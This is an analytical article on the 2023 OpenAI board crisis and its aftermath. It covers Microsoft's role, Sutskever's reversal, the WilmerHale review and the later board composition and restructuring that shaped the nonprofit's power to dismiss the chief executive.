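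Peer pressure is harder to measure. Toner said in 2024 that many employees feared retaliation if they did not support Altman. She had reason to play down the support for him, but the last hundred or so employees to sign must have been under considerable pressure, since refusing would have been conspicuous by then. Peer pressure explains the first 500 signatures less well. Without the late signatures, the letter would have looked less overwhelming, but the threat to OpenAI would have been much the same.

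### What Microsoft did

Microsoft had no seat on the board and received no warning of the firing. Nadella testified that someone should have contacted him beforehand as OpenAI's "largest investor and strategic partner", according to Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud*. He said he could not get clear answers from the directors about their reasons, and wondered whether "jealousies" were involved. Molo, Musk's lawyer, suggested to him that the public charge about Altman's candour was explanation enough, which is unconvincing because the charge included no examples.

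Wang reported that Nadella denied demanding Altman's reinstatement and said Microsoft was trying to stabilise OpenAI. Another of Musk's lawyers, Marc Toberoff, called Microsoft "instrumental" in bringing Altman back. McCauley said Nadella wanted things restored. That is compatible with his denial, since he could want Altman back without demanding it.

The texts suggest, however, that Nadella took part in the negotiations. On Sunday Altman told Murati that D'Angelo was trying to get the other directors to agree to a "configuration", and that he and Nadella had told D'Angelo it "doesn't work". If Altman's account is accurate, he and Nadella were on the same side in negotiating the terms of his return. Murati certainly saw Nadella as an ally, telling Altman that she was "hoping Satya can help undo this".

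Microsoft's most important contribution was the job offer. Nadella presented it as self-protection. He feared that Altman and Brockman would found a competitor or go to Google or xAI, and wanted to "hang on to the band". He had good reason to worry, because Microsoft had taken on what he called a "massive dependency" on OpenAI, according to GeekWire. The offer also let OpenAI's staff threaten to move together to a company that already had the computers and money they needed. Without it, resigning would have meant scattering to different employers or waiting for a start-up that did not exist.

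Nadella made the point himself in a podcast interview during the crisis, saying of OpenAI that "we are below them, above them and around them". At the trial he explained that he had been talking about technology (computing power below, products such as Microsoft's Copilot assistant above) and wanted to reassure customers. Zilis took it to mean complete control, and called it "terrifying". She overstated the case, since Nadella could neither stop the firing nor choose the new directors. But he could make OpenAI's collapse survivable for Microsoft, while the directors had no similar protection against it.

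### Sutskever's reversal

Sutskever signed the letter too. On Monday he wrote that he deeply regretted his part in the board's actions, and he later voted to reinstate Altman.

After Altman and Brockman lost their seats, the board had four members, so Toner, McCauley and D'Angelo could still outvote Sutskever when he changed his mind. But they lost the unanimity they needed to act without a meeting, and the support of the man who had brought them the case against Altman. Early that morning Murati told Scott that they were "close to having the board resign". "For real this time?" he asked. She answered that it seemed so, because "Ilya signed our petition".

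Sutskever had badly misjudged the staff. He said in his deposition that he had not expected them "to feel strongly either way", and rejected a published claim that he had expected them to cheer. According to Reuters, he avoided the internet for most of the weekend and did not know at first about Microsoft's plan to hire OpenAI's employees. He may therefore not have realised until late how close the company was to breaking up. He also said that he was not worried about losing his shares. They were worth about $7 billion by May 2026, but his lawyer would not let him say what he had thought they were worth in 2023.

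Sutskever did not withdraw his accusations. In 2025 and 2026 he still described Altman's conduct much as he had in the memo, so he probably regretted the damage to OpenAI more than his judgement of Altman. He left OpenAI in May 2024, later saying that he had "a big new vision" better suited to a new company, and founded Safe Superintelligence.

### The settlement

The two sides reached a deal late on Tuesday 21 November, San Francisco time. Altman returned as chief executive and Brockman as president. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. Taylor became its chair, with D'Angelo and the economist Larry Summers as the other two members.

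According to The New Yorker, Altman had repeatedly insisted that every director who voted to remove him should go. But he could not legally force them out, so he needed their agreement and made three concessions to get it: neither he nor Brockman returned to the board, he accepted an inquiry into his conduct, and D'Angelo stayed on the board.

D'Angelo was the obvious choice if any of the old directors was to stay on the new board. Sutskever had changed sides, and Toner had become a target of the staff's anger. D'Angelo had run a technology company for years and had been dealing with Altman, Nadella and Murati throughout the weekend. Keeping him also meant that at least one member of the new board had read the Sutskever memo and knew firsthand why the directors had acted.

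Microsoft got less than it wanted. It had reportedly sought a board seat for itself, and it put forward 14 candidates. Lopatto reported that none of them joined the board in November. Only one joined later, Sue Desmond-Hellmann, a former chief executive of the Gates Foundation. The other investors may have done better, since Taylor was reportedly on a list of possible directors they had drawn up over the weekend.

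## What did the new board and the WilmerHale review settle?

Altman got his job back before anyone had investigated the charges against him. The investigation fell to the new board, and in practice to two of its three members, Bret Taylor and Larry Summers.

Summers had been US Treasury secretary and president of Harvard University, and neither he nor Taylor had worked at OpenAI. The old directors had to agree to hand over to them, and Altman had to agree to work under them. Taylor and Summers later wrote that the former board, including Toner and McCauley, had asked them to serve. OpenAI staff had also suggested Taylor in their letter, so the directors don't seem to have imposed him on Altman.

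OpenAI (2023) announced an observer seat for Microsoft along with the new board. An observer can attend meetings but cannot vote, so Microsoft was less likely to be surprised again. Microsoft gave up the seat in July 2024, while competition regulators in Europe and the United States were looking into its ties to OpenAI. It said it was leaving because it was satisfied with the new board's progress.

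### What WilmerHale found

Taylor and Summers formed a special committee to oversee the review. D'Angelo was not on it, which was sensible because he had voted for the firing and was an obvious witness. The committee interviewed several law firms and hired WilmerHale on 8 December 2023, choosing Anjan Sahni and Hallie Levin to run the inquiry.

The lawyers reviewed more than 30,000 documents and held dozens of interviews with former directors, executives, advisers to the old board and others, according to the summary OpenAI published on 8 March 2024. They examined the complaints about management and governance the old directors had received, and other issues they found themselves. OpenAI did not name any of these issues.

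WilmerHale attributed the firing to a breakdown in trust between the directors and Altman. It found that they had not been moved by worries about whether OpenAI's products were safe and secure, how fast the company was developing them, the state of its finances, or what it had told investors, customers and business partners. This fits the later testimony fairly well, since Toner and McCauley also complained mainly about dishonesty and resistance to oversight. But trust and safety are harder to separate than OpenAI's wording suggests, because the directors thought Altman had misled them about the DSB's safety reviews, among other things.

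Taylor told reporters that the review had also "concluded the board acted in good faith" (OODA Loop, 2024). The published summary does not include that phrase, but two of its findings support it. The lawyers concluded that the directors' statement of 17 November "accurately recounted" their decision and reasons, and that the directors had believed the removal would ease OpenAI's management problems. These findings count against theories of a hidden motive, such as the theory that D'Angelo wanted to protect Poe.

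WilmerHale was much more critical of how the directors fired Altman. It found that they had acted in a hurry, without warning the people most affected, conducting a full inquiry or giving Altman a chance to respond. It also found that they had not expected the firing to destabilise the company.

WilmerHale found that the directors had acted within their "broad discretion" in firing Altman, but that his conduct "did not mandate removal".

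### Why this did not clear Altman

That last finding falls short of an acquittal, because conduct mandates removal only if directors would be wrong to keep the person on. A chief executive could mislead his board several times without reaching that point, particularly if the company might collapse without him. A board with broad discretion can also dismiss a chief executive who has told no lies. The finding could therefore stand whether most of the charges in the Sutskever memo were true or most were false.

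OpenAI published no conclusions from WilmerHale on particular charges against Altman, such as whether he gave Murati a false account of Kwon's legal advice or made up the claim that McCauley wanted Toner removed. WilmerHale would have had to reach conclusions on such charges to clear him.

The board, not WilmerHale, declared "full confidence" in Altman and Brockman. Taylor and Summers had recommended that the board endorse the decision to rehire them. This was a judgement about who should run OpenAI in March 2024, when the consequences of dismissing Altman were already well known.

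### A review without a published report

Nobody outside OpenAI can check the findings. Ronan Farrow, who covered the review for The New Yorker in April 2026, said in an interview, *Ronan Farrow on Sam Altman’s ‘unconstrained’ relationship with the truth*, that those responsible "kept it out of writing" and that only an 800-word press release came out. By contrast, WilmerHale's inquiries into the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom had led to hundreds of published pages. Farrow said many of the legal experts he consulted found the lack of a written report extraordinary.

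It is unclear whether a full report exists. In March 2024 OODA Loop wrote that the lawyers had submitted one and that OpenAI had chosen not to publish it. OpenAI's summary mentions several briefings to the committee but no written report, which fits Farrow's account better than OODA Loop's.

Lawyers sometimes report orally because the other side in a lawsuit may be able to demand a written report. Musk had first sued OpenAI eight days before the review's conclusions came out. Even so, OpenAI could have told the public which allegations WilmerHale examined and what it concluded about them. The old directors had made an inquiry one of their conditions for leaving, and the staff who had demanded Altman's return still did not know what he was alleged to have done.

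Critics also question whether the review was independent. This criticism seems weak as an accusation against Taylor and Summers personally. Sutskever, who had written the memo against Altman, testified in 2025 that WilmerHale had interviewed him and that he had no reason to doubt the two men's independence. Taylor and Summers wrote that Toner and McCauley had both provided "ample input".

The circumstances of the review are more worrying than the people who oversaw it. Taylor and Summers got their seats through the deal that brought Altman back, and nearly all of OpenAI's employees had threatened to leave if he didn't return. If WilmerHale had found that Altman must go, the committee would have had to restart the crisis. Even honest people running a thorough inquiry could have been relieved by a finding that let everyone stay.

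### The exchange in The Economist

Two of the former directors, Toner and McCauley (2024), made their case in The Economist in May 2024, in *AI firms mustn’t govern themselves, say ex-members of OpenAI’s board*. They wrote that they had joined the board "cautiously optimistic" that OpenAI could be a model for responsible AI development, but now believed that self-governance "cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives" and wanted governments to regulate AI firms. They argued that if any company could have governed itself, it was OpenAI, because a charity was in charge and the directors' job was to uphold its mission.

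In a passage quoted by The Decoder, they also repeated their criticism of Altman, blaming "long-standing patterns of behaviour" that they believed had undermined the board's oversight of "key decisions and internal safety protocols".

These two parts of the essay are not fully consistent. The directors said they dismissed Altman because they could not trust him, a problem that a charity without investors can also have. Profit mattered more in the following days, when investors wanted Altman back and employees stood to lose a tender offer. Even then, the directors lost partly because of their own mistakes, above all their refusal to give reasons, and a better prepared board might have won.

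Still, Toner and McCauley claimed only that self-governance is not *reliable*, and that claim is well supported, since the safeguard fails when a few unpaid directors handle one weekend badly. OpenAI's history cannot show whether government regulation would work better. Fan and Nguyen, who also start from the firing, propose combining the two through a law requiring AI companies to have safety committees on their boards.

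Taylor and Summers replied in The Economist that they did not accept the former directors' claims about events at OpenAI. They said the WilmerHale review had "thoroughly examined" these issues, and they regretted that Toner kept returning to them. They added that in six months of nearly daily contact they had found Altman "highly forthcoming on all relevant issues". They also wrote that OpenAI had released ChatGPT as a research project, using a model that had already been available for more than eight months.

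Much of this does not answer Toner and McCauley's complaints. Taylor and Summers wrote that the review had rejected the idea that a safety concern "necessitated" replacing Altman, but the finding they quoted was about the directors' motives. Toner and McCauley had complained that Altman made it hard for them to oversee safety at all. The history of ChatGPT may explain why nobody thought to tell the board about the launch, but it does not contradict Toner's complaint that nobody did.

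Taylor and Summers' own experience of Altman is better evidence because they dealt with him constantly. But a law firm was investigating him for about half of those six months, so he had a strong reason to be forthcoming.

That same month, OpenAI was in trouble over exit agreements that put departing employees' vested equity (shares they had already earned) at risk. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former safety researcher, said he had given up his equity to avoid being bound by one. According to Fortune (2024), Altman replied that OpenAI had never taken back any equity and wrote, "I did not know this was happening and I should have." If that is true, he was not hiding the agreements from the board. But it also means that former employees, rather than the company's own oversight, brought the problem to light, which somewhat supports Toner and McCauley's general argument.

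### The board since March 2024

When the review ended, Altman rejoined the board. OpenAI (2024) announced three new directors the same day: Sue Desmond-Hellmann; Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony; and Fidji Simo, then chief executive of the grocery delivery company Instacart.

The board also adopted new governance guidelines, tightened its conflict-of-interest policy and created more committees, including one on OpenAI's mission. It opened an anonymous whistleblower hotline, which was probably the most useful change, because in 2023 senior staff's complaints had reached the directors as screenshots in a disappearing email.

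Simo left the board in 2025 for a senior job at OpenAI. Summers resigned in November 2025 for reasons unrelated to the events of 2023, after a congressional committee released his correspondence with the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein.

The new board nearly gave up the power that the old board had used to fire Altman. In December 2024 OpenAI proposed turning its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company that must also pursue a stated public benefit. The new company would run the business, and the nonprofit would run charitable projects in areas such as health and education. *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), by Not For Private Gain, a coalition critical of the plan, credits the attorneys general of California and Delaware with most of the improvements that followed. The two officials obtained 20 concessions before agreeing not to object.

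OpenAI completed the conversion in October 2025. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept control of the company, OpenAI Group PBC, and received 26 per cent of its shares. Microsoft held roughly 27 per cent, and employees and other investors held the remaining 47 per cent, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*.

Three people have joined the Foundation's board since June 2026. Two of them run banks and joined while OpenAI was considering a stock market listing as early as 2027, according to *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms* (Dina, 2026). The third is Paul Christiano, who led OpenAI's alignment research (work on making AI systems do what people intend) until 2021. If nobody has left in that time, the board now has eleven members.

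| Director | Background | Joined | Vote on the company's board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bret Taylor (chair) | Former co-chief executive of Salesforce | 2023 | Yes |
| Sam Altman | Chief executive of OpenAI | Rejoined 2024 | Yes |
| Adam D'Angelo | Chief executive of Quora | 2018 | Yes |
| Sue Desmond-Hellmann | Former chief executive of the Gates Foundation | 2024 | Yes |
| Nicole Seligman | Former general counsel of Sony | 2024 | Yes |
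| Paul Nakasone | Retired US Army general | 2024 | Yes |
| Zico Kolter | Computer scientist, chairs the safety committee | 2024 | No, observer |
| Adebayo Ogunlesi | Infrastructure investor | 2025 | Yes |
| David Vélez | Chief executive of Nubank | 2026 | Yes |
| Robin Vince | Chief executive of BNY | 2026 | Yes |
| Paul Christiano | Founder of the Alignment Research Center | 2026 | No, observer |

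D'Angelo is the longest-serving director, as Inside Philanthropy notes, and the only one left of the four who voted to dismiss Altman.

Christiano is the closest thing to a critic that the board has appointed since 2023. The OpenAI Foundation called him "an independent voice" on whether the industry's safeguards are adequate. He wrote that he was not endorsing OpenAI's safety practices by joining, and that the world should judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results" (Christiano (2026), in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*). By that standard, an unpublished review is weak evidence, because outsiders cannot verify it.

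### Can the nonprofit still dismiss the chief executive?

The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, can probably still remove Altman, but no longer directly. In 2023 its directors ran the whole organisation and could vote him out. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), which records the terms OpenAI accepted, only the Foundation's board can appoint the company's directors, and it can also remove them. The memorandum gives it no power to dismiss the company's chief executive, a decision that normally belongs to the company's own board. If the company's board refused to dismiss him, the Foundation would first have to replace enough of that board's members.

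For now the two steps would involve mostly the same people, because nine of the eleven Foundation directors also sit on the company's board. If ordinary majority voting applies, five of those nine could dismiss Altman without involving the Foundation. But Not For Private Gain worries that directors with two roles may put the company first, which would make the Foundation's power "effectively meaningless". According to Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*, the Foundation's directors "largely defer to Altman". Kolter and Christiano, who sit only on the Foundation's board, would have no vote on the company's.

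Investors have also gained the power to remove company directors, which they did not have in 2023. Removal requires a two-thirds shareholder vote, and shareholders cannot remove more than a third of the board in any twelve months. If the Foundation voted its 26 per cent against a removal, about nine-tenths of the other shares would have to support it.

The Foundation has kept more of its authority over safety. Its Safety and Security Committee can halt a model's release even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it, and the company's directors must consider only the mission when they decide safety and security matters. Kolter, who chairs the committee, can attend all of the company's board meetings and receives the information its directors regularly get. The 2023 directors could in principle have blocked a release too, but they complained that Altman did not tell them what was being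 released. Kolter's access should help with that if the executives keep the company's board informed.

Dismissing a chief executive would also be more expensive for the charity than in 2023. At the end of 2022 it held less than $19 million in assets. Three years later its shares and share rights in OpenAI were worth about $167 billion, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). A repeat of November 2023 would put much of that value at risk, and the directors would have to weigh their reasons for acting against the charitable work it could fund.
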